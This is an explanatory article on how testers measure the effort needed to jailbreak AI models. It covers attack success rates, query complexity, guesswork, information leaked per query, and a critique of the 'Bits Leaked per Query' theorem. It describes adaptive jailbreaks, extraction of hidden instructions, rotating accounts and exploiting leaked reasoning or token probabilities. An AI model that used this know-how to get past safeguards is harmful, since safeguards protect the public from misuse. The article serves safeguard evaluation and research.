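# Measuring how much effort it takes to defeat AI safeguards

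## What attacker effort is and why it is measured

Attacker effort is what a person has to spend to get harmful help from an AI model whose developer has tried to prevent it. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers measure effort in queries (one query is a request to the model and its reply), computation, hours of work or money. They can then compare a model's safeguards with those of another model or its previous version.

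The help that AI models give can be substantial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes research in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. Researchers call such a gain uplift when the skill could be used to cause harm. The Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also carries out its own attacks on models' safeguards, usually in partnership with the companies that build the models.

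### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the people who attempt them

Suppose a publisher of crime novels offers readers a chatbot that will discuss any of its 40 books but must never reveal a murderer. The publisher trains the model to decline requests for a murderer's name, adds a filter (a second program that reads every reply and blocks any that names the culprit), and suspends accounts that keep asking. Each of these is a safeguard, which for a real model is a measure meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A reader who still gets the chatbot to name a murderer has found a jailbreak, an input or procedure that gets forbidden help despite the safeguards.

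A universal jailbreak is a single form of words that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every request they are meant to block. It is more worrying than a jailbreak that works once, because anyone can reuse it. A seriously harmful project also takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's attacks on leading models, Davies (2025) likened a universal jailbreak to a recipe and distinguished it from a one-off case in which a model produces something toxic.

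How often a jailbreak must work to count as universal is a matter of convention. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds under stated conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when its success rate exceeds 75 percent in at least one domain of misuse. By that rule, a jailbreak must spoil at least 31 of the 40 novels to be universal. The Institute also considers the quality of the answers. Its universal jailbreaks draw out forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would give it.

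Timm and colleagues cite several kinds of real attackers: lone actors who used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. A lone actor may have a free account and a weekend to work, while a state can pay a team for months.

Attackers also reach the model by different routes. Someone at a chat window types one message at a time, while a customer of the programming interface (API) can have a script send thousands. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that this can create new weaknesses. Open-weight models give the widest access, since their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals and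 switch off the filters with little effort, and the developer can no longer repair the safeguards on that copy. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Closed access offers little protection if the safeguards behind it are weak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked without changes for anyone with API access.

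### Why testers ask about cost

Nearly every safeguard can be broken, so asking only whether someone can break it is not very useful. The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) likewise reports that researchers in general "consistently find techniques" for getting around safeguards.

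Newer models can still be broken. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public contest that the company ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and produced 157,308 breaks. The hardest of the 24 ranked models to break was broken by 0.3 percent of messages, and the easiest by 11.4 percent. The contest's success rate could be reported as 2.8 percent (breaks per message), 26 percent (participants with at least one break) or 100 percent (ranked models broken). All three figures are correct, so a success rate is nearly meaningless without a statement of how it was measured.

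A yes-or-no verdict also hides progress. The Institute tested how well two systems, released six months apart, resisted biological misuse, and it broke both. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while the newer one took more than seven hours and a jailbreak that the team had to invent. Davies called time to break "a pretty rough metric", and it is, but it shows a fortyfold difference between two systems that would get the same yes-or-no verdict. Attack success rates can mislead in the same way. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other only on the tenth attempt, but a test that allows ten attempts scores both at 100 percent.

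Making safeguards harder to defeat is useful even if someone can always defeat them, partly because attackers have limited resources and many will give up on an attack that takes more effort than it seems worth. Delay also helps because every additional hour of probing is an hour in which the developer may notice the account, and companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The Institute argues more broadly that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes easily and widely available.

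Timm and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection, which is that an attacker who fails with one model can try another. The attacker needs only enough effort to defeat whichever model is easiest to defeat among those good enough for the purpose, and one developer's investment in safeguards does not raise that amount.

### The work factor in cryptography

Anyone can, in principle, break an everyday cipher by trying every key, so cryptographers have long measured a cipher's work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break it. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's internet traffic, and its 128-bit version has 2^128 possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

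That calculation assumes that no method is much faster than trying every key. For many schemes, the support for this assumption is that breaking them would require solving a mathematical problem that many people have failed to solve quickly. HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, relies on the difficulty of finding how to rotate one regular grid of points in many dimensions to match another. AES doesn't rest on a single named problem of this kind, and people trust it because its fixed, public design has withstood 25 years of attacks.

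A work factor is an estimate, and a better attack can lower it suddenly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's models found a hidden symmetry in HAWK that two rounds of expert review had missed. Experts had estimated that recovering a key for the smallest version would take 2^64 steps. The new attack needs 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Finding it took 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing charges. Another attack completely broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

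In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, and noted that the weaknesses "have always existed". Breaking those systems had always taken less effort than people supposed, and the discovery changed only their estimate of it. The companies describe the usual remedy in the same statement, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

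AI safeguards have faced some attempts to break them, but they have little of the other evidence that supports confidence in ciphers. Nobody can show that jailbreaking a chatbot requires solving a famous mathematical problem. A chatbot learns its refusals in training, and its filters are often trained models too, with gaps that their developers cannot list in advance. The designer of a cipher can lengthen the key and calculate how much work this adds for an attacker, but the developer of a safeguard has no equivalent way to increase its strength. Scrutiny also doesn't accumulate in the same way, because a new model replaces the old one within months and testing starts again.

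Being more capable does not seem to make a model much harder to fool. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between models' scores on a science test and their resistance in a public attack contest. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for under a tenth of the differences in robustness. The money and work that a developer puts into defences seem to matter far more.

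### Upper and lower bounds on effort

E is the least effort anyone would need to break a given safeguard. No one can observe E directly. Testers observe particular attacks, and what they can conclude about E depends on whether each attack worked.

If an attack succeeds with effort e, then E is at most e. Later discoveries can only lower this upper bound. The bound is also fairly easy to check. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that when an attack runs from start to finish, like the one on HAWK, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A theoretical speed-up takes much longer to confirm. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to trust a result that the model had produced in a week. Most jailbreaks can be checked by running them, but someone has to judge whether the reply is accurate and would really help.

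The upper bound applies to a particular kind of attacker. A specialist who breaks models for a living succeeded in seven hours, and the Institute expects a novice would take far longer. Once the specialist's jailbreak is public, though, a novice needs only the time it takes to copy it.

A failed search supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose testers try every attack in some set A, up to a budget b, and nothing works. They learn that any successful attack in A requires more than b. But E is the minimum over all attacks, including those outside A, so it may still lie anywhere below b. The failure therefore gives a lower bound only for the attackers who were tried.

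FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000, but adds that this "is not a certificate of safety". The estimate applies to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit the way FAR.AI did. The toolkit left out adaptive attacks, in which each new query depends on the replies so far, although Timm and colleagues describe such attacks as powerful.

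The omission could matter a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Nasr and colleagues on 12 recent defences, most of whose designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr's team got past the defences more than 90 percent of the time using "adaptive" attacks, a term they used somewhat more broadly to mean attacks built to counter the particular defence. The designers' tests may have been accurate for the attacks they included, but they measured the minimum effort over a small set of attacks A, and readers took that minimum for E.

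### Entropy, bits and mutual information

Some measures of effort count what an attacker learns, using a unit from information theory. Suppose the publisher's chatbot is asked about a novel with 16 suspects by a reader who has not opened it and thinks each suspect is equally likely to be the murderer. The chatbot will not name the murderer, but it truthfully answers yes-or-no questions about them.

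Entropy is the average uncertainty about an unknown, measured in bits. For an unknown X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

With 16 equally likely suspects, this comes to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so the reader is as uncertain as someone guessing four tosses. Prior knowledge lowers the figure to about 2.95 bits for a reader who starts by giving the butler a one-half chance and spreading the rest evenly over the other 15 suspects.

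Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the chatbot's reply, then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen the reply. Suppose that eight of the suspects are women and the reader, back at even odds, asks whether the murderer is a woman. Either answer leaves eight names, or 3 bits, so the reply carried 1 bit. Three more questions that each halve the list will finish the job.

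Now suppose the reader asks whether it was the gardener. A yes identifies the culprit and provides 4 bits, but the chance of getting one is only 1 in 16. A no rules out one suspect and provides about 0.09 bits. The average is 0.34 bits per question. Asking about the suspects one at a time takes between eight and nine questions on average, while halving the list each time takes four. If the chatbot answered by tossing a coin, its replies would provide no bits, however many questions the reader asked.

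Unlike the failed searches, this small case gives a lower bound that covers every attacker. Three yes-or-no replies can come out in only eight ways, which is too few to tell 16 suspects apart, so no plan of questioning is certain to finish in three questions. The bound holds only if each reply contains nothing beyond a yes or a no. A real model answers in paragraphs, and testers have to estimate how much information those paragraphs reveal.

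### Four families of measure

Query complexity is the fewest queries an attacker needs to reach a stated goal at a stated reliability. Leakage per query is the number of bits that one reply gives the attacker about a stated unknown. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found in its experiments that the number of queries an attack needed fell roughly in proportion as this leakage rose. A success-by-budget curve plots the attack success rate against the number of attempts, or the amount of another resource, that the tester allows. Other measures give the total computation, expert hours or money that an attack takes.

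## Query complexity: how many attempts an attack needs

If an attacker with a stated goal will tolerate a chance ε of failure, the query complexity is

N(ε) = the smallest n such that some strategy of n queries fails with probability at most ε.

The number of attempts an attack needs is meaningful only if the tester specifies the attacker's goal, which might be one forbidden answer, a universal jailbreak or the text of a hidden instruction. The tester also has to specify how much the attacker knows about the model, from nothing to almost everything. Whether the model replies with a bare refusal or something more informative also has to be specified, and it matters a great deal.

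The definition also has to account for the attacker's uncertainty about the model. For any one model that can be jailbroken, some strategy happens to open with a working jailbreak and so needs only one query. To get a useful number, the tester has to look for a single strategy that does well across a range of models the attacker can't tell apart beforehand.

### One candidate in 4,096

Suppose the crime publisher's editors can unlock their chatbot with a passphrase of two words, each from a public list of 64. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible phrases. If all are equally likely, a reader trying to find the right one lacks log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information.

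If the chatbot answers every wrong phrase with the same refusal, an attacker can only work through the list of 4,096 phrases one at a time. This takes (4,096 + 1)/2, or about 2,048 tries on average. An attacker who wants a 99 percent chance of success must be prepared to make 4,056 tries. One who picks a phrase at random each time, without keeping a record, will need 4,096 on average because some phrases will be repeated.

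Now suppose the chatbot also says whether the right phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet. The reader can try the phrase in the middle of the list, discard the half that the reply rules out, and repeat with what remains. Twelve replies are enough to identify the phrase, and the reader uses it in the thirteenth query.

The uncertainty is 12 bits in both cases, but a failed try under the first rule removes almost none of it. The first failure rules out one phrase in 4,096, which gives log₂(4,096/4,095), or 0.00035 bits. Including the small chance of success, the first try gives only 0.0033 bits on average. The alphabetical hint gives about one bit, as much as 2,048 plain refusals in a row. Plain refusals also don't show where to look next, so an adaptive attacker does no better than one who fixed the order of guesses in advance. The theorem in *Bits Leaked per Query* gives a general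 formula for this relation between bits and queries.

*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) proves a similar gap for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In one family of possible models, built around a core of 2ⁿ models, an investigator who sees the label that the model returns can find the trigger in n queries. An investigator who sees only whether each trigger worked must, in the worst case, try every candidate but one. The more detailed reply helps an attacker only if it distinguishes between the remaining candidates. In a second family, an investigator who sees labels may still rule out only one model at a time, and the search takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ queries.

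### Finding an input that works, and identifying a hidden fact

Finding a phrase that works and learning which phrases are valid are the same task only when there is a single valid passphrase. Suppose instead that 40 of the 4,096 phrases work, and the chatbot again gives plain refusals. Someone guessing will need about 100 tries on average to find one that works, but nearly 4,000 to find all 40.

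The uncertainty about which 40 phrases work is about 321 bits, so nobody could be sure of identifying the whole set with fewer than 321 yes-or-no replies. That lower bound is more than three times the number of replies it takes to find one working phrase. A tester who measured how much an attacker doesn't know about a model's weaknesses, and reported this as the effort of a jailbreak, would confuse the effort of finding every weakness with the effort of finding one.

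Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) proved in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that evading a filter can take far fewer queries than mapping its boundary. Their spammer sends test messages to find the smallest change that gets a message through. The filter divides all possible messages into two regions, one of which is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. Mapping the boundary of that region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features the filter examines. For the most natural way of measuring change, the number of queries needed to find one message that passes with close to the smallest possible change grows only polynomially.

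Most jailbreaking is search in this sense. Identification applies when the attacker wants a particular secret, such as a developer's hidden instructions to the model, and has to know that the answer is correct.

### Guesswork

Attackers seldom think all candidates equally likely. They have favourites, and they try those first. The number of guesses this takes is called guesswork, and *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) describes it as the natural measure where each guess gets an immediate yes or no. If the candidates in order of likelihood have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, the expected number of guesses is

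E[G] = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + …

Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that when the entropy H is at least 2 bits,

E[G] ≥ ¼ · 2^H + 1.

The bound for 12 bits is 1,025 guesses, about half the true average for the 4,096 phrases. High entropy therefore guarantees a high average number of guesses, but an attacker may still be likely to succeed early, because a few very long searches can produce a high average by themselves.

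Suppose the editors instead keep the factory default passphrase, which everyone knows, half the time and otherwise pick at random from 2²² (about 4.2 million) longer phrases. The entropy is again 12 bits, because whether they kept the default adds 1 bit and the choice of a longer phrase adds 22 bits half the time, or 11 on average.

| | 4,096 equally likely phrases | A default phrase and 2²² others |
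|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Chance that the first guess works | 0.02% | 50% |
| Guesses for a 50% chance | 2,048 | 1 |
| Guesses for a 99% chance | 4,056 | about 4.1 million |
| Average guesses | about 2,048 | about 1.05 million |

The two schemes have the same entropy, and the second takes 500 times as many guesses to break on average, but half of all intruders would break the second on their first guess.

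Entropy fails here because, as Bonneau points out in *The science of guessing*, it measures how many questions of the form "is it in this set?" an attacker needs on average. That number is 12 for both schemes, but it doesn't measure how many attempts an attacker needs when they can only ask "is it this one?"

The average number of guesses does have an entropy of its own. Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, bounded it from below using the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, which gives more weight to the long tail of unlikely candidates. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) states the result with its matching upper bound. For M candidates,

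(Σ√p)² / (1 + ln M) ≤ E[G] ≤ (Σ√p)².

This puts the first scheme between 440 and 4,096 guesses and the second between about 129,000 and 2.1 million, a difference that ordinary entropy can't capture. Massey showed that entropy also fails in the other direction. In his construction, a distribution over two million candidates can have an entropy of 0.03 bits, with the first guess right 99.9 percent of the time, yet require 1,001 guesses on average.

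For misuse, the most important question is how many guesses an attacker needs for a given chance of success. Glaser (2025), in *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen*, recounts Pliam's 2000 proof that entropy alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on that number. Glaser's own approximation requires both the entropy and a measure of how widely the candidates' probabilities vary.

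A few very strong passwords can distort the average number of guesses needed to break an account. Bonneau examined 32 million passwords leaked from the gaming site RockYou in 2009. A little over twenty users appeared to have chosen random 128-bit strings, and those accounts alone push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, more than any attacker could make. Yet from data on nearly 70 million Yahoo users, Bonneau estimated that ten guesses per account would break about 1 percent of accounts. A few requests that are nearly impossible to get answered can distort the average number of queries per jailbreak in the same way, so the chance of success within a fixed number of queries is a better measure to report.

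### A lower bound from the entropy of a decision boundary

All these figures assume a known list of candidates. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020; published at ICML 2021) derives a lower bound for trained classifiers, where no such list exists.

The classifier sorts inputs, such as images, into two classes, and the attacker tries to make it misclassify them by changing them slightly. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the training method, but not the examples used to train this particular classifier or any random choices made in training. In each query, the attacker sends an input and sees which class it gets. After these queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering inputs, which can change each input only by a limited amount. The rule succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that a fully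 informed attacker could cause. Query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker succeeds for 99 percent of training sets.

Imagine training the classifier over and over on fresh examples. The decision boundary, the surface that separates the two classes, will come out differently each time. Let s be the largest share of these classifiers on which any single fixed rule succeeds, and let κ be the permitted chance of failure. Then

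query complexity ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

The proof models the attacker's strategy as a binary tree. Each yes-or-no reply selects one of two branches, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q endpoints, each with one rule. No rule works on more than a share s of the classifiers, so together the rules cover at most a share 2^q · s. They have to cover at least 1 − κ, which gives the bound q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s). (Głuch and Urbanke make the last step using the entropy of the endpoint that the attacker reaches, with the same result.) When the decision boundary varies a lot from one training run to the next, which they call high entropy, s is small and the attacker needs more queries.

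For the passphrase, s is 1/4,096, and with κ at 0.01 the bound comes to 12 queries. That is accurate for a chatbot that gives alphabetical hints but far too low for one that only refuses, which takes about 4,056 queries to defeat with 99 percent reliability. The formula assumes that each reply gives the attacker a full bit of information, even when it gives less. The bound does still hold when some passphrases are more likely than others. With the default phrase in use, s rises to one half and the bound falls to a single query.

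Głuch and Urbanke worked out the bound for two learning algorithms on artificial tasks. The first, nearest neighbour, gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Their data lay on two parallel lines, one for each class. They proved that the number of queries an attacker needs to come within a set fraction of the maximum error grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples near it, so learning one stretch tells an attacker almost nothing about the others. A classifier that separated the same data with a single straight boundary would be far easier to attack, because two short searches would locate two points on the boundary and the attacker could work out the rest from them, however much data the developer had used.

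The second algorithm is a quadratic neural network, a small network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its task was to tell apart two spheres, one inside the other, in d dimensions. It learns an ellipsoid boundary, which is a stretched sphere. Because the data look the same from every direction, the attacker can't predict the direction of the stretch. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, for a simplified version of the network's errors, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d. They conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. They also expect roughly d² queries to be enough, since about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid completely. For the 500-dimensional version that earlier researchers had tested, the number of queries needed would then be somewhere between the order of 500 and the order of 250,000.

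Several of the bound's assumptions fail for a chatbot. A written reply that can take 4,096 distinguishable forms can carry 12 bits, which lowers the bound for the passphrase from twelve queries to one. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker also needs a rule that works across a whole population of inputs, which is closer to a universal jailbreak than to a prompt that gets a single forbidden answer. They note that attacking one given input is a separate question. Their limit on how much an input may change has no obvious counterpart in text, where an attacker can reword a request completely.

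The greatest difficulty is s, which for a language model would be the share of possible training runs on which one fixed jailbreak works. No developer can afford to train a frontier model thousands of times to measure s. The limited evidence, such as the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggests that s can be high. If one known jailbreak works on half of the models that a developer might have trained, the minimum number of queries that the bound guarantees is less than one.

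### What a raw count hides

Even an exact query count would leave out what the queries cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, called the total number of queries an incomplete measure and proposed

cost = (all queries × base price) + (flagged queries × penalty),

where a flagged query is one that the system recognises as bad. The penalty might be a suspended account. They studied attacks on image classifiers and found that half or more of the queries in existing attacks would be flagged. One attack took 9,731 queries and another 4,555, which makes the second look more than twice as efficient. But the first had 4,975 flagged queries and the second 3,843, so where penalties dominate, the second is only about 23 percent cheaper. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that testers publish both counts, so that others can put in their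 own prices.

Even queries that are not flagged can use up many accounts. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, calculated how many accounts an attacker would use trying to get banned images past the filter on the social network X. They assumed that X suspends an account after ten violations and allows 2,400 posts a day, and that the attacker opens a new account on reaching either limit. Attacks designed to avoid flags can make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts, and the million unflagged ones about 400.

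If a provider suspended each account after ten refusals, the reader would need about 205 accounts to find the passphrase without hints and two with them. The provider might step in before suspending 205 accounts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert defenders.

An attacker can also do most of the work on another system. Głuch and Urbanke based their definition partly on a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker used the target's replies to train a stand-in and then prepared the attack on the stand-in. Practice on one target often carries over to another. When Bonneau simulated 1,000 guesses per account against French-speaking Yahoo users, the best list of guesses for French speakers broke 10 percent of accounts, and the best list for Vietnamese speakers, the worst mismatch in the study, still broke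 2.1 percent. If practice on a similar chatbot cut the 4,096 passphrases to 16 plausible ones, the publisher would log eight or nine attempts on average, even if the reader had made thousands more elsewhere.

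## Bits leaked per query

A wrong passphrase drew either a plain refusal, which revealed almost nothing, or an alphabetical hint worth about one bit. A real model's reply can reveal much more. Some services show the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Some also report token probabilities, the chances the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) it might have written next. An attacker can use all of this to choose the next query.

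*Bits Leaked per Query*, by Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, gives a formula that uses the information a service reveals to calculate how many queries an attacker needs. If the formula were correct, a provider could measure the leakage and set its query limits to match. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025, but the proof contains errors. The formula also gives wrong answers in very simple cases, so the paper's experiments are more useful than its theorem.

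### The formula and the sequential test

Let Z be everything the attacker sees in reply to one query, and let T be the unknown that the attacker is after. T might be the text of a developer's hidden instructions, or a yes-or-no label for whether a jailbreak succeeds. The leakage per query is the mutual information I(Z;T). For an attacker who accepts a chance ε of error, Kaneko and Baldwin claim a minimum of

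N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries, even if each query depends on the replies so far. (In the formal theorem, the denominator is the leakage of the most revealing query available.) With ε at 1 percent, log₂(1/ε) is 6.6. A service that leaked 0.01 bits per query would then hold out for about 664 queries, and one that leaked 0.1 bits for about 66. Extra reliability would be cheap, since cutting the error from 1 percent to 0.01 percent only doubles the count.

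Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker can match this minimum with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. If T is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, the attacker calculates how much more likely each reply would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. The attacker adds the base-2 logarithm of this ratio to a running total, which rises with evidence for yes and falls with evidence for no. The attacker stops when the total rises above log₂((1 − ε)/ε) or falls below its negative, at which point the chance of a wrong verdict is at most ε. The test ends early if the first few replies strongly favor one answer.

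### Seven models and three kinds of attack

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 and three of the open model OLMo 2 on three tasks. In the first, the attacker tried to extract the hidden instructions that a developer had given the model. The second was jailbreaking. In the third, called "relearning", the attacker tried to recover Wikibooks articles that the researchers had made the model unlearn. Extraction and relearning counted as successful when the recovered text had a similarity score of at least 0.80 with the original. A jailbreak counted as successful when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful, which is a lenient test because a flagged reply may still be wrong or useless.

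The attacker saw the answer alone, with token probabilities, with the model's reasoning, or with both. Two of the attacks were adaptive, and a third, non-adaptive attack kept rewording the request until a version worked. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

An attacker who could see only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

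Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against their estimate of the leakage, both on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, the points lie on a line with a slope of −1. The average slopes across the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the non-adaptive attack. Kaneko and Baldwin write that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1, although their table lists one p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05 (0.039, for DeepSeek-R1). With about twenty regressions, chance alone would produce roughly one such value.

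The fit is impressive, but a slope of −1 shows only that the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage. It doesn't determine the constant, so an attack that always took ten times the theoretical minimum number of queries would have the same slope. The non-adaptive attack's flat slopes are nearly guaranteed by its design, since an attacker who ignores the replies gains nothing when they contain more information.

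### Where the proof fails

The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links an observer's chance of error to the uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no T with even odds, the inequality gives

N · I ≥ 1 − h(ε),

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. The right-hand side can never exceed one bit, because T contains only one bit. At an error of 1 percent it is 0.92 bits, but Kaneko and Baldwin have 6.6. They correctly observe that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and then conclude that N · I must be at least log₂(1/ε). This doesn't follow. Putting log₂(1/ε) in place of h(ε) gives N · I ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε), which is negative for any error below one half and so rules out nothing.

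A simple example refutes the formula. Suppose a reader thinks a novel's murderer is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and asks the publisher's chatbot which. One truthful answer leaks one bit and settles the question. Under the formula, however, the reader would need at least seven questions to be 99 percent sure and at least ten to be 99.9 percent sure.

The paper has another version for secrets with K possible values:

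N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

When the values are equally likely, this is a correct use of Fano's inequality, but the bound depends only slightly on ε. For the 4,096 passphrases, the numerator is 10.9 bits at an error of 1 percent and 11 bits at one in a million. Kaneko and Baldwin simplify it to log₂(1/ε) for large K and present that as the general rule. Under the simplified formula, an error of one in a million would require about 20 one-bit replies, but twelve alphabetical hints identify the phrase with certainty.

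The main theorem has a separate problem when attackers choose queries based on earlier replies. The total leakage is the sum of the information each reply adds to the replies before it. The theorem caps each reply's contribution at the leakage of the most revealing opening query, but a later query can reveal more once earlier replies have shown the attacker what to ask.

Suppose the chatbot guards 1,000 random bits stored in one of two files, and the other file returns only noise. An attacker can use one query to learn which file holds the secret. Any other query reads ten bits from a file the attacker chooses. Until the attacker knows which file is the right one, a read leaks five bits on average, because half the time it returns noise. After that, each read of the right file leaks all ten. If the formula for many-valued secrets uses the initial five bits as its denominator, it gives a minimum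 of 198 queries at an error of 1 percent, but the attacker needs only 101, one to find the right file and 100 to read it.

The preprint of *Bits Leaked per Query* assumes that the pairs of replies and targets are independent across queries. The final version drops this assumption, but for many-valued secrets it instead assumes that, given the secret, the replies are independent and all follow the same distribution. An adaptive attacker changes the question between queries, so the replies generally do not all follow the same distribution. The faulty step for yes-or-no targets appears in both versions.

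### Jailbreak success is not a hidden fact

Even a correct theorem of this kind would fit jailbreaks badly. It treats T as a fixed fact that the attacker wants to identify. In a jailbreak, T is whether the attempt worked, which depends on the query and which Kaneko and Baldwin compute from the reply. An attacker can therefore identify T without error and still fail, as when a reader knows for certain that a passphrase has failed but is still locked out.

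An attacker can succeed by retrying blindly, without learning anything from the model's replies. If every attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of at least one success after 459 attempts, and a 99.99 percent chance after 917. The number of attempts grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining chance of failure. Kaneko and Baldwin instead describe a sharp transition, in which an attacker needs about 1/ε queries if the model leaks almost nothing (their abstract calls this "quadratic"), but only log(1/ε) if it leaks even a little. This transition does not follow from the theorem, and it does not occur with blind retrying.

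The definition of success may also explain part of the measured correlation. If the success label comes from the same reply that the attacker sees, its mutual information with the reply equals the label's entropy. That is 0.011 bits for an attack that works once in 1,000 queries and 0.081 bits for one that works once in 100. The first attack takes ten times as many queries and has about a seventh of the leakage, so something close to the inverse law would appear even if neither attacker used the replies. Extra signals also could not add information about the label, because the answer already determines it. Any rise in measured leakage would need another explanation, perhaps a higher attack success rate or an estimator that works better with more signals.

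Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small neural network to estimate the leakage, I(Z;T), in three standard ways, each designed to give a lower bound, and kept the highest estimate. They call the result conservative. A low estimate is conservative for a claim that a service leaks at least a certain amount, but it can overstate the minimum number of queries an attack needs. If the true leakage is 0.1 bits per query and the estimate is 0.05, the formula gives 133 queries instead of 66. The estimates also come from the queries that the attacks sent, while the theorem requires the most revealing query that anyone could send.

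### What survives

The formula for many-valued secrets can be repaired. Let I* be the most that any query can leak to an attacker in any state of knowledge, including one who has already learned a great deal. Then, for K equally likely secrets,

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I*

holds against every adaptive attacker. In the example of the two files, I* is ten bits and the bound is 99 queries, just below the 101 that the reader needs.

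The repaired bound applies to attackers who want a particular secret, such as a developer's hidden instructions. It depends on I*, which is hard to determine. Running attacks gives only a lower limit on I*. A safe upper limit has to come from the form of the reply, and for free text that limit is high. A reply of 500 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry about 8,300 bits, enough to copy out 500 tokens of hidden instructions. The bound is therefore useful mainly where a service restricts its replies to a few fixed forms.

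The log(1/ε) rule is correct for noisy tests, though with a different denominator. Suppose the chatbot answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 90 percent of the time and errs independently each time, so each reply leaks 0.53 bits. Someone who repeats the question until one answer leads the other by three will need 3.7 questions on average and will reach the wrong conclusion once in 730 cases. Waiting for a lead of six takes 7.5 questions on average and reduces the errors to about one in 531,000. Doubling the number of questions therefore roughly squares the odds of being right, as the logarithmic rule implies. But for the test that stops at a lead of three, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives a minimum of 18 questions, almost five times the number needed.

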